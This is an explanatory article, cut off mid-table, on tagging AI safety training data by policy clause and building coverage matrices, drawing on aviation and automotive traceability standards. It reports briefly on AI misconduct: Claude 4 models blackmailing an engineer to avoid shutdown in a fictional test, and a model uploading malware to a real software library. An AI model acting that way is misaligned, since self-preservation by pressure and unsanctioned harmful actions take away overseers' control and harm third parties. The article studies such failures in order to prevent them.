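# Clause-level provenance tags and coverage matrices for safety training data

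## Safety training data, written policies and requirements traceability

A clause-level provenance tag is a label on a piece of AI training data that identifies the written rule the data is meant to teach and the version of the document containing that rule. A coverage matrix is a table built from these tags that shows which rules have training data and which have none. The idea comes from safety engineering, where makers of aircraft and car software link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In AI, it applies to the data that developers use to train models to follow company policies and laws.

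### How a model learns rules from examples

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers train those habits afterwards with smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets. Safety training examples are the items in this later data used to shape safe behavior, and they come in three forms.

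The simplest kind of safety training data is a demonstration, a prompt paired with a good answer. Training on it makes the model more likely to answer that way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of demonstrations at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In each one, a user in an ethically ambiguous situation could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. One scenario concerns a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.

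A preference pair has one prompt and two answers, one ranked above the other, and training pushes the model toward the better answer and away from the worse. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a university project, generates such pairs from rules that OpenAI has published. In one of its starting prompts, a teacher wants a story about a magical forest for a second-grade class, and the related rule is "Be unobjectionable if shared with children". A pair built on this prompt might rank a gentle adventure above a version with a gory ending. One model writes prompts meant to provoke a violation, a second model replies, and a judge model checks for violations, for up to five turns. The reply that breaks a rule becomes the worse answer in the pair. The model being trained is then given the rules and answers the same prompt, and its reply becomes the better answer.

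In a reinforcement-learning task, the model makes its own attempts at an answer instead of learning from one the developer supplies. A grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, a task might pair a request for a convincing phishing email with a grader that awards a point when the model declines. Most of the basic harmlessness tasks that Kutasov and colleagues used were roughly like this, with a user message that made a harmful request or tried to talk the model out of its rules.

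When the model is an agent, meaning that it uses tools to do things like read mail, run code or move money, the training item is a trajectory. This is the full record of a run, including the request, the tool calls, their results and the final answer. Suppose a shop requires a human's approval for any refund above $200, and a customer asks the shop's agent for $350. An agent that pays before getting approval and then writes a polite, accurate message has broken the rule, but nobody could tell from the message. A grader therefore has to read the tool calls and their order. One trajectory can also involve several rules. In this example, the agent probably opened the customer's account to find the purchase, and a privacy rule governs that step.

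Anthropic found that the form of safety training data matters. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all the harmlessness tasks used to train the company's Claude 4 models were chats without tool calls. In a fictional test, those models sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down, which the researchers now attribute largely to gaps in the safety training. When they added tool definitions to the chat tasks, models improved faster on tests of this kind, even though no task required the tools. A count of examples per rule would not have shown the gap if it combined chats with trajectories.

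### Where the rules come from

A usage policy is a company's set of rules for its customers. OpenAI's covers how people may use ChatGPT and the API that other developers use to build on its models. A model specification covers the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a small group of hard rules that no user or developer can override, plus a larger group of defaults that they can. For example, a hard rule applies to a request for help with a bomb, while a user can override a default by asking the model to insult them as a joke. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. It published the current 84-page version in January 2026, and Microsoft followed on September 14 with a "humanist AI code of conduct", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

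Regulations are binding rules from a public authority, such as the European Union's AI Act or its data protection law, the GDPR. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) draws on 74 regulations and policies, arranges them as trees, and splits them into 12,985 separate rules. The working unit in all of these documents is the clause, the smallest numbered or separable piece of text that states one rule. Many clauses bind only the company, and training a model on conversations would not teach it to keep them.

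These documents are not themselves training data, so a person or a model has to turn them into examples. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and names humans as its main audience. Anthropic has Claude do much of the work of producing examples, using the constitution to write conversations in which it might matter, write responses in line with it, and rank possible responses. A company may end up with a long document and thousands of examples, with no record of how they are connected except in the memory of the people who ran the process.

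A developer has practical reasons to record that connection, most plainly that the rules change. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists new and retired sections. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found many passages moved or reworded, often piecemeal, but judged the document philosophically and practically similar to the old one. A training example filed under a section number could now refer to the wrong text even though its answer is still right, so a provenance tag has to include the version as well as the clause. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI also conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.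 With tags, its staff could at least find the examples tied to rewritten clauses and check them one by one.

How much else tags could do for a developer depends on why models stray from their specifications in the first place. OpenAI gives four reasons:

- training lags behind updates to the text;
- training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident;
- no training can cover every situation;
- a model can give right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

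Tags directly address the lag. They also help with coverage where the uncovered situations fall under clauses that have no examples. They might reveal some of the accidents, such as a batch of examples written for a clause that no longer exists. The last reason concerns what the model learned from its examples, which a list of those examples doesn't show.

Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that published specifications of model behavior do the public little good without evidence that models follow them. He distinguishes between evidence from observing the model and evidence about the developer's procedures, and finds gaps in both. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex covers the avoidance of data-destroying actions, but in his reading it does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses to ask for approval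 when it should. He proposes that developers report a test result for every behavior in the specification or explain why there is none. He also suggests that they describe at a high level how the specification feeds into their training data.

The Harvard Gazette reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, arguably in breach of one of the constitution's "hard constraints". Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows something 100 percent of the time because it is in the constitution. An investigator of such a case would want to know whether the model had ever trained on an example of that constraint and whether any of those examples involved tools, and without clause-level tags would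 have to search the data and guess.

### Requirements traceability

Software engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Gotel and Finkelstein defined requirements traceability in 1994 as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. Forward tracing starts from a requirement and finds the design, code and tests that came from it. Backward tracing starts from a piece of code or a test and finds the requirement behind it. An IEEE engineering vocabulary describes the backward direction as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". Each recorded connection is called a trace link, and safety standards for aircraft software (DO-178C) and cars (ISO 26262) require such links.

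In principle, traceability is simple to apply to training data. The clause replaces the requirement, the safety training example replaces the code, and the provenance tag is the trace link between them. The shop from the refund example might have a policy with three clauses. The numbers below are invented.

| Clause (shop policy, version 2) | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Graded agent tasks |
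|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Never give one customer's address to another | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| 4.2 Get a human's approval before refunding more than $200 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| 4.3 Confirm a customer's identity before deleting an account | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the table forwards, from clauses to examples, shows that nobody has written an example for clause 4.3. The shop can find this gap without running the model. The zero at the end of row 4.1 is less obvious, but it is the same sort of gap that Anthropic found in its chat-only data. The shop's model has been trained on examples of keeping addresses private in conversation, but on none where it has the customer database open.

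The backward check takes the examples one at a time and looks for the clause behind each. Suppose the shop's data also includes sixty demonstrations in which the assistant refuses to discuss a competitor's prices. None of the three clauses requires that. These orphan examples don't appear in the table, whose rows are clauses, so only the backward check will find them. Perhaps an earlier version of the policy contained such a rule, or a contractor made it up. In either case, the shop is training a behavior that its written policy doesn't cover.

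### How established the practice is

Most of the parts exist in published systems. Wang and colleagues generate forward, from rule to example, by turning OpenAI's rules into preference pairs. They sample ten small specifications of 8 to 13 rules each and report between 277 and 720 pairs for each specification. Their table therefore has a row for each specification, while a coverage matrix would have a row for each rule.

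*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) comes closer to tagging each record. Each of its training records (1,828 compliant and 880 violating before balancing) contains a request and the relevant policy clauses. A separate program checks the clauses and returns "unknown" when there is too little evidence for a verdict. The records are used to train guard models, which screen an agent's conduct from outside, so the clauses do not show what the agent itself learned.

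*Safety Compliance* (2025) is an example of the backward direction. It uses a trained model to sort existing safety data under chapters of the EU AI Act and the GDPR. A chapter is a much coarser unit than a clause.

*ESCROW* (2026), a method for maintaining business agents, includes a prompt that has a language model compare a company's policy with the agent's "skill bank" (its store of skills) and list every clause that the skills do not exercise, one record per clause. The prompt forbids the model to invent requirements that the clause does not express. If the prompt were applied to a training set instead, the output would be a list of the empty rows in a coverage matrix.

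Clause labels are also useful in experiments. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) wrote a fictional charter of seven clauses for an AI that assigns ships to trade routes. They trained models on documents about all seven, used only five in the later fine-tuning examples, and tested on the other two. This design works only if the experimenters know which clauses each example covers. It is probably the cleanest use of clause-level records in the public literature, though seven invented rules are far easier to keep records for than a real specification.

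The idea has gone furthest in testing. In *SpecEval* (2025), outside researchers have one model write prompts for each statement in a developer's published specification and another judge whether the developer's model complied. OpenAI has since published a similar evaluation of its own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) released 596 prompts that cover 225 "load-bearing" clauses, about 2.6 prompts per clause, and touch every policy section of the Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short rubric, and a grader model scores each response from 1 to 7, with 6 and 7 counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also text-only and mostly simple everyday cases;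 OpenAI measures agent behavior internally by other means.

That is the closest thing to a coverage matrix that any laboratory has published, but its cells count tests rather than training examples. No laboratory seems to have published a clause-by-clause table of its safety training examples. Searches of preprints, company publications and news up to early November 2026 found none, but they did not cover system cards, the long reports that laboratories release with new models, which could contain such a table.

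The laboratories may well hold some or all of such records privately. Anthropic's process for the ethical-advice demonstrations, as Kutasov and colleagues describe it, begins by splitting the constitution into smaller sections and ends with Claude rewriting each response with the relevant section in view. Since that section is known when the response is rewritten, storing it as a tag would take one extra field. Publishing the counts could be harder. Chan expects that details of how developers generate training data may be too commercially sensitive to release, and he notes that a developer can send a government client a less redacted version than the public gets.

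## How DO-178C and ISO 26262 use traceability, and where neural networks break the chain

An AI laboratory that tags its training data by clause can keep the tags private, but an aircraft manufacturer has to show its trace records to the aviation authority before its software can fly. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, wrote the standard that governs those records, DO-178C, which came out in January 2012.

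The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognizes DO-178C in Advisory Circular 20-115, last revised in 2017, as an "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness rules. A manufacturer may propose another route, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a technically identical document in the same year, under which any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Allowing alternatives leaves some room for software, such as a neural network, that cannot meet every part of DO-178C as written.

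### Following one requirement down the DO-178C chain

Suppose an airliner must warn its pilots when the cabin loses pressure. (The details are fictional.) The chain starts with a system requirement, which covers the equipment as a whole. In this case, the crew must get a warning once the cabin air is as thin as the air outside at 10,000 feet. Engineers then write high-level requirements for the software's part. For example, the software must switch on a warning light within one second of the measured cabin altitude passing 10,000 feet.

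That still leaves a programmer with choices, so the engineers refine it into low-level requirements, which DO-178C defines as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". For the pressure warning, these might be to read the sensor every tenth of a second, convert the reading into an altitude with a given table, and switch on the light after two readings in a row above 10,000 feet. The engineers also decide on an architecture, which is how the program is divided into components and how those components connect. A programmer writes the source code from the low-level requirements and the architecture. Testers write tests from the requirements. One test might feed in simulated readings that climb from 9,900 to 10,100 feet and check that the light comes on in time.

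At each step someone records a trace link, which can be as simple as a code comment. In an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), an engineer looks up the requirement that a function implements and types its number in a comment above the function. The comment doesn't prove that the code is right, but Aravantinos and Diehl argue that writing it makes people think about why the code is there, and that they may discover a problem when they can't think of a reason.

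Forward tracing finds missing work. If the requirements also include a warning for a failed pressure sensor, and no code links to that requirement, somebody probably forgot to write the code. Backward tracing finds functions that no requirement accounts for, such as one left over from an older model that silences the warning while the aircraft is on the ground. The engineers have to delete that function or find out who wanted it and write the requirement down.

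Some low-level requirements have no parent for a good reason. The designers might add a watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer if the program freezes, even though no high-level requirement mentions one. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developers must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. A restart at the wrong moment could delay the pressure warning, and the programmers may not be the best people to judge whether that matters. A similar rule would suit the orphan examples in an AI developer's training data. The shop that trained its assistant to refuse questions about a competitor's prices may have had a reason, but whoever is responsible for the policy ought to know about it.

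Reviewers also check tests in both directions. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that they first confirm that every requirement has tests, then measure which parts of the source code those tests exercise. Code that the tests never reach may be an unintended function or a sign that the requirements or tests are incomplete.

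How much of this a developer has to do depends on the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C sorts software into five levels and attaches a list of objectives to each. An objective is a condition the developer must meet, such as having high-level requirements that trace to system requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker | Low-level requirements and their trace links |
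|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Required |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Required |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin | 62 | 5 | Required |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 | Not required |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Not required |

Code coverage requirements also tighten with the level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also take every yes-or-no decision both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

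The big drop in the table is between Levels C and D. A Level D developer still traces high-level requirements to system requirements and tests the software against them, but does not have to show how the code relates to anything more detailed.

### The automotive version

Car makers work under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The traceability chain begins when engineers identify a hazard, such as a car braking hard on a motorway with nothing ahead of it, and write a safety goal to prevent it. They grade the goal from ASIL A up to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity level) according to how badly people could get hurt, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. From the goal they derive safety requirements for the vehicle's systems, and from those, requirements for the software. Every safety requirement needs a link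 to the goal or requirement it came from, to whatever implements it and to the way of verifying it.

The links support a safety case, the structured argument that the car is safe enough to put on the road. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, a workshop volume edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017), Sahar Kokaly describes links that would also record which changes to a component matter. If an engineer only renames the component, the linked part of the safety case needs no review. Clause tags could use the same distinction, so that staff don't have to recheck examples when only the wording of a clause has changed.

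Neither standard dictates the order of work. Engineers may write code before its requirements, provided that the finished set is coherent. By the same reasoning, a developer may tag a training set after building it, though Aravantinos and Diehl advise against leaving the links to the end.

### Evidence that trace links help

Until about a decade ago, no published study had evaluated whether requirements traceability was worth the effort. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) ran a controlled experiment in which 71 people redid real maintenance tasks on two third-party software projects, with trace links for only half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on problem solving than on programming skill. With the links, they were on average 24% faster at a given task and produced 50% more correct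 solutions.

Those are large effects for what amounts to an index. But the participants received the links ready-made, so the experiment left out the work of creating and maintaining them. It also measured how well people changed software, not how safe the software was. An AI developer's staff would face a comparable task when a clause changes and they need to find and revise the examples tied to it. I expect some of the benefit to carry over, although nobody seems to have run that experiment.

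Rempel and Mäder (2017), in *Preventing Defects*, studied whether traceability affects software quality in 24 medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they calculated how far the existing links would support a given development activity and compared the result with the component's defect count. Mäder's summary in the workshop volume reports that traceability significantly affects the defect rate, but doesn't give the size of the effect. The study was observational, so some of the relation may exist because careful teams both keep good links and write fewer bugs.

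Other work makes the benefit look more conditional. Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues (2019), who ran an experiment with 49 professional developers, say that earlier studies of explicit traces in code had usually relied on small numbers of students. In *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022) studied links from a requirement back to the people and documents it came from. They reviewed the literature and surveyed practitioners, and found that the benefits depend strongly on the practitioners, their tasks and their projects.

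The quality of the links is a separate problem. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of the trace records in companies' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of medical devices. All the companies had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Links were missing or redundant, and some joined items at such different levels of detail that the link's purpose was hard to tell. Rempel found that projects often add traceability as an afterthought, and that the links decay as the software changes.

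He also asked traceability experts to rate different faults from 1 (minor) to 5 (major), and 13 replied. On average, they rated a required type of link that was missing entirely at 4.38, a wrong type of link at 4.0, and a superfluous link at 2.15. By those ratings, a clause with no examples is a worse fault than an example with no clause. That may be less true of training data, because a superfluous link doesn't change a program's behavior, but an example with no clause can change a model's.

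People are less reliable reviewers than one might hope, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of automation with human review. In the workshop volume, Chitre, Hayes and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which they had assumed that human analysts would improve software-generated links. The results contradicted that assumption.

### Where training breaks the chain

A neural network computes its output by combining its input with a large set of numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples well enough. The code that does the arithmetic is fairly simple, and a programmer can trace it to a requirement. But that code is much the same whether the network recognizes runway signs or pedestrians. The networks differ mostly in their weights, which no engineer wrote or can interpret.

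Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel therefore consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to the functions that a network performs. The coverage check fails as well, because almost every input passes through the same arithmetic. They cite an earlier finding that "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage" of a network. A tester could satisfy the coverage rule with that one input and learn almost nothing about the network's behavior.

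One response is to trace the network as a whole. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), by Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the aviation company Xwing, lists what determines the output of a network that no longer learns: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network, and the current input. The first four are fixed before takeoff. The paper proposes that developers keep versions of every dataset, so that they can reconstruct any version later, and record the source and labels of each image. These records link a network to the exact data it was trained on, but they don't link a particular behavior to particular images.

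The automotive industry faced the same question when deep learning became the leading method for a self-driving car to recognize what is around it. In the 2017 workshop volume, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán asked where the trace from a requirement such as stopping for pedestrians should end. They saw three candidates:

- a "safety cage" of protections around the network, which would itself remain opaque;
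- a model of the network's inner workings that a human can interpret;
- the examples that developers used to train and test it, such as a million images of people crossing the road.

Clause-level provenance tags belong with the last of these. Borg and his coauthors left the choice open and planned a literature review and discussions with engineers to find out which would satisfy a certifier.

Aravantinos and Diehl worked out the training-data option in more detail. They argue that a requirement that calls for a neural network generally has no low-level version. If engineers could break "recognize a pedestrian" into instructions precise enough to program from, they would write the program and wouldn't need the network. DO-178C defines low-level requirements and architecture as containing everything a programmer needs to write the code, so Aravantinos and Diehl replace these with everything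 a training program needs to produce the network: the dataset, the network's architecture and the training settings.

They then try to trace the dataset up to its requirements. One example requirement is that a car should recognize obstacles in an urban context. Every image in the dataset shows a town, so every image traces to the requirement, and the links don't justify including any particular image. They therefore propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the urban setting into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image then traces to a part, and each part to the requirement. If too many images trace to one part, the part is probably too broad to be useful. If too few do, it may be so narrow that nobody could ever fill all the parts. They leave open how many is too many. Policies raise the same difficulty, since thousands of examples could carry a tag for a clause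 like "Be unobjectionable if shared with children" and still cover only a few of the ways to break it.

For choices that nobody can justify from requirements, such as the number of layers, Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing decisions by linking each new version of a network to the previous one and to a measurement showing an improvement. They admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming to have got it right the first time.

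The paper's appendix reprints the anonymous reviews from SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference that rejected it in 2019. One reviewer praised the discussion but objected that tracing requirements to training data "does not give any confidence that a trained DNN will fulfill its HLR" (a deep neural network's high-level requirements). This is a good objection, because in the ordinary chain a code reviewer can read a low-level requirement beside its code and judge whether they match, but nobody can make that judgment by reading ten thousand street scenes beside a set of weights. A dataset can contain every kind of junction and still produce a network that misses cyclists at roundabouts.

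The objection does not affect the other use of the links, which is finding gaps in the data. An empty roundabout category is worth finding before training, whatever the network would have learned from a full one. Aravantinos and Diehl claim roughly this much for their model, which they present as a way to justify the presence of each item and spot situations that the data might not cover. They rely on testing for confidence in the network itself, and they expect that no network will pass all of its tests.

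### Getting a network through at Level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel found a way to fit a network into DO-178C without solving the tracing problem. They move training out of the software process and into system design. The trained network then enters the software process as a design model from which developers can directly write code, so it counts as low-level requirements. The written requirements that engineers prepared before training serve as the high-level ones. This has a precedent in DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for software built from executable models.

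The link that cannot be traced is now the one between the written requirements and the network, and the authority does not require it at Level D. The researchers checked each objective and concluded that a network can meet all those that apply if it learns from labeled examples and stops learning before it goes into service. Testers still have to check the network against every high-level requirement. Its weights are still unreadable, but the argument works because a failure at Level D has only minor effects.

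### The runway sign classifier

The next step was Level C, where the missing link matters. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system that finds and identifies airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. Their earlier Level D design only shows the signs to the pilots. The new version could trigger a cockpit alert or automatic braking, for instance if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without the controller's approval.

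Their system contains two neural networks, which they made as different as they could. Different people built them, in different programming languages and with different architectures, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A safety monitor compares the outputs and passes on a result only if both networks identify the same sign and draw boxes around it that overlap enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the researchers set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

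They treated the datasets as high-level software requirements, because the data define what the system does, and wrote explicit requirements for the images. The images had to come from three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego) and cover four kinds of weather and four times of day. The requirements also set three ranges each for the camera's distance from the sign, height above the ground and sideways offset from the sign's center line.

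While preparing the data, they tagged each image file with the requirements it served. A tool they had written, DataTrace, fetched the requirements from the project's database, linked them to the tagged files and printed a traceability matrix. This is the nearest published relative of a clause-by-clause table for training data, with conditions of the runway in place of clauses. The researchers used it to check a sample of images against their tags, and a chart of the same counts to see how evenly the images were spread. The matrix that they print gives these numbers:

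| Condition | Images with each tag | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fair 228, rain 108, fog 96, snow 48 | 480 |
| Time of day | Dawn 180, morning 156, dusk 144, afternoon 72 | 552 |
| Airport | Boston 218, San Diego 48 | 266 |
| Distance from the sign | One row for all three ranges | 552 |
| Camera height | One row for all three ranges | 552 |

The printed matrix has no row for San Francisco or for sideways offset. Every row it has contains images, so the dataset looks well covered on a quick reading.

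The time-of-day rows add up to 552 images but the weather rows to only 480, although the requirements list no other weather, so 72 images seem to have no weather tag. There are also 72 afternoon images, but we can't tell from the totals whether they are the same ones. Checking the files would take a few minutes, and nobody would have known to check without the tags.

The distance row has a different weakness. It counts all 552 images in the set, as in the urban example from Aravantinos and Diehl, so it shows only that every image was taken from some distance. The count would be the same if all the images were taken from between 10 and 12 meters.

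The largest gap is in combinations of conditions. Three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each of distance, height and offset make 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 situations. Each image covers only one, so 552 images leave at least 744 situations (57%) empty, even though every row in the matrix is filled. If the 72 images without a weather tag can't be assigned to a situation, at least 816 are empty. Snow accounts for 324 situations and has 48 images.

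Some of these gaps don't matter. It almost never snows in San Diego, and the data requirements cover each condition only separately, so an empty combination doesn't violate them. But fog at dusk from 15 meters away might still matter for a pilot in Boston, and the matrix has no cell for that combination.

The researchers then assessed their system against 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. They left out those for planning, configuration management and source code, which they considered no harder for a network than for other software. They counted 14 objectives as met directly. They counted another four, which concern tests of the executable code, as met by the network model instead. They justified the remaining five by the redundant architecture, which combines the two different networks and the monitor.

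Their line-by-line table uses the redundancy for only four objectives: identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, showing that tests cover the low-level requirements, and showing that tests execute every statement. The tagged images counted toward other objectives, as part of the evidence that the test cases were correct and complete. Training breaks the links that the four objectives require, so even with tagged images the researchers needed a second network to make up for the missing trace between the requirements and the first.

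That substitution also has limits, because the monitor catches an error only when the networks disagree, and both learned from simulated airports. Both might misread a dirty or half-hidden sign of a kind that neither simulator produces. The second network, trained on images from the X-Plane simulator, reached 100% average precision on its test set, but that set contained the same sort of data as its training set.

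### Guidance for learned components

Regulators have been working on rules that fit neural networks better. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a joint effort (groups WG-114 and G-34) to write a certification standard for machine learning in aircraft. In 2023, Dmitriev and colleagues still described everything available as anticipated guidance and thought final standards might take several more years.

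EASA developed the idea of learning assurance, which moves the burden of proof from code to data and training. Gariel and colleagues summarize an early version from a report by EASA and the company Daedalean on a runway detector. Developers should be able to trace data to its origins and show that it covers the conditions in which the system will operate. Training should be repeatable and settle on a stable result. Developers should then verify the finished network's performance and how it runs on the aircraft.

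Dmitriev and colleagues compared each of their Level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found no counterpart for the four they had justified by redundancy. In effect, EASA had stopped asking for the links that a network can't provide. Its guidance does have counterparts for reviewing written requirements and for testing the trained model against them. It also has one for checking that the data are complete and correct, but in their reading it addresses that objective only partly, for the test set.

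In November 2025 EASA opened a public consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation. The International Organization for Standardization had already published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. The document supplements ISO 26262 and defines a separate life cycle for datasets, in which developers write requirements for a dataset, build it and verify it against them, much as they would with software.

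## Which parts of a policy or law can become training clauses

The team that built the runway sign classifier wrote its own data requirements, so it could choose ones that were easy to count, such as fog, dusk and Boston. An AI developer usually starts from prose that lawyers and policy staff wrote for people to read. Someone has to decide what counts as one rule in that prose before anyone can tag an example. The paragraph numbers aren't enough to decide this, because one numbered paragraph often contains several rules, and one rule sometimes runs across several paragraphs.

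### How the unit changes the count

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents software that turns policies into machine-readable rules and tests it on Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which cover high-risk systems. The software marked 21 passages as likely to contain rules, extracted 63 rules from them and kept 51 after merging duplicates. A developer could justify a coverage matrix with 21, 63 or 51 rows.

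Even the merging involves judgment. One of the merged rules requires the company to document that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough to detect bias. The other requires the company's records of data processing to state why sensitive personal data were necessary and why alternatives would not work. Datla and colleagues treat these as a single obligation. But a company could write the justification in an internal memo and leave it out of the processing records, and a matrix with one row for both rules would have nowhere to record that failure.

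Clause coverage also depends on how a company writes its policy. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the usage policies of several AI companies into rules, and its percentages imply 13 clauses for OpenAI and 82 for Anthropic. One clause without examples would therefore lower clause coverage by almost 8 percentage points at OpenAI and by about 1 at Anthropic, so outsiders would learn very little from comparing the two companies' coverage percentages.

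Grouping rules by topic also changes the total. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) extracts 405 rules from a model specification and places 162 of them under more than one topic, which makes 625 entries. A developer who built a coverage matrix from the topic lists would count those 162 rules more than once.

### Splitting one prohibition

Lu and colleagues' collection includes the rule "do not infer an individual's emotions in the workplace and educational settings", with an exception for when the inference is necessary for medical or safety reasons.

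An atomic rule is one that cannot be divided into smaller rules. Lu and colleagues give the example "Do not distribute drugs or firearms", which becomes one rule about drugs and another about firearms. The emotion rule likewise becomes one rule for workplaces and one for educational settings. The exception covers two reasons and probably applies to both settings, so it adds four permitted cases.

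Suppose a developer has forty examples for this rule, and in all of them the model declines to work out from an employee's emails whether she is angry with her manager. Clause coverage then depends on the split:

| What counts as a clause | Rows | Rows with examples | Clause coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Each setting | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Each setting and each permitted case | 6 | 1 | 17% |

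The six-row version is the most useful because it shows that the developer has written only examples of refusals. A model trained on those might also refuse a school counselor who asks whether a student's messages suggest a risk of self-harm, which the exception seems to allow. A good example for an exception shows the model helping, so the exception needs its own identifier. If both kinds of example had the same clause number, nobody could tell from the count that one kind was missing.

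Splitting can reasonably stop at the distinctions made in the text. The text names both workplaces and schools, and someone can break the workplace rule while keeping the one for schools, so each setting deserves its own row. The text doesn't distinguish between emotions inferred from a voice and emotions inferred from an email. These are different situations under the same rule, and a developer who wants to track them can add columns.

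Definitions don't get rows, because they aren't rules, but they determine what the rules that use them cover. The emotion rule leaves open whether tiredness is an emotion. If the company later defined it as one, an example in which the model tells a manager that a night-shift worker sounds tired could change from acceptable to forbidden, even though the rule's wording stayed the same. The provenance tag should therefore also list any definitions that the example relies on. Datla and colleagues' software gives definitions less weight when it looks for rules, which makes sense for finding rows, but the developer then has to store the definitions elsewhere.

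Cross-references are harder, because a single sentence may contain only part of a duty. *BifrostRAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the U.S. federal safety rules for construction sites. One provision requires covers over holes, and a provision in another section specifies how those covers must perform. A builder who uses a cover that is too weak complies with the first provision but violates the second, so a training example about hole covers should be tagged with both provision numbers.

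Provisions can apply together even when neither cites the other. For example, one requires inspections after rain and another deals with water that collects in an excavation, and a foreman in a storm has to follow both. Zhang and colleagues wrote 93 questions that each need several provisions to answer. They measured recall, the share of the relevant material that a system finds. Their own system reached 85.5% and OpenAI's standard document search reached 69.5%. A developer who relies on software to find connected clauses should expect it to miss some.

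### Rules for the model, the company and the customer

A clause is trainable if a model can follow or violate it through what it says or does. *Detecting Inconsistencies* uses a similar test, adding a statement to its list of rules only if it addresses the assistant and describes the situation and the behavior specifically enough for someone to judge compliance.

That test suits a model specification, which is mostly about the model. Laws and usage policies mostly address companies and customers, so for them it is better to ask whether a model's reply or tool call could break the rule.

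The table applies that question to eleven provisions. The California rows come from section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*, part of SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The Mistral rows are clauses that Lu and colleagues took from the French company's terms.

| Provision, in short | Who has the duty | Can a model keep or break it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5: do not exploit vulnerable people | Companies that supply or use the system | Yes, in how it treats them |
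| EU AI Act, Article 10(5)(a): document why other data would not suffice to detect bias | Company that provides the system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 10(5)(f): record why sensitive data were necessary | Company that provides the system | No |
| SB 53 (a): write, follow and publish a safety framework | Large developer | Not directly |
| SB 53 (b): publish material changes to the framework within 30 days | Large developer | No |
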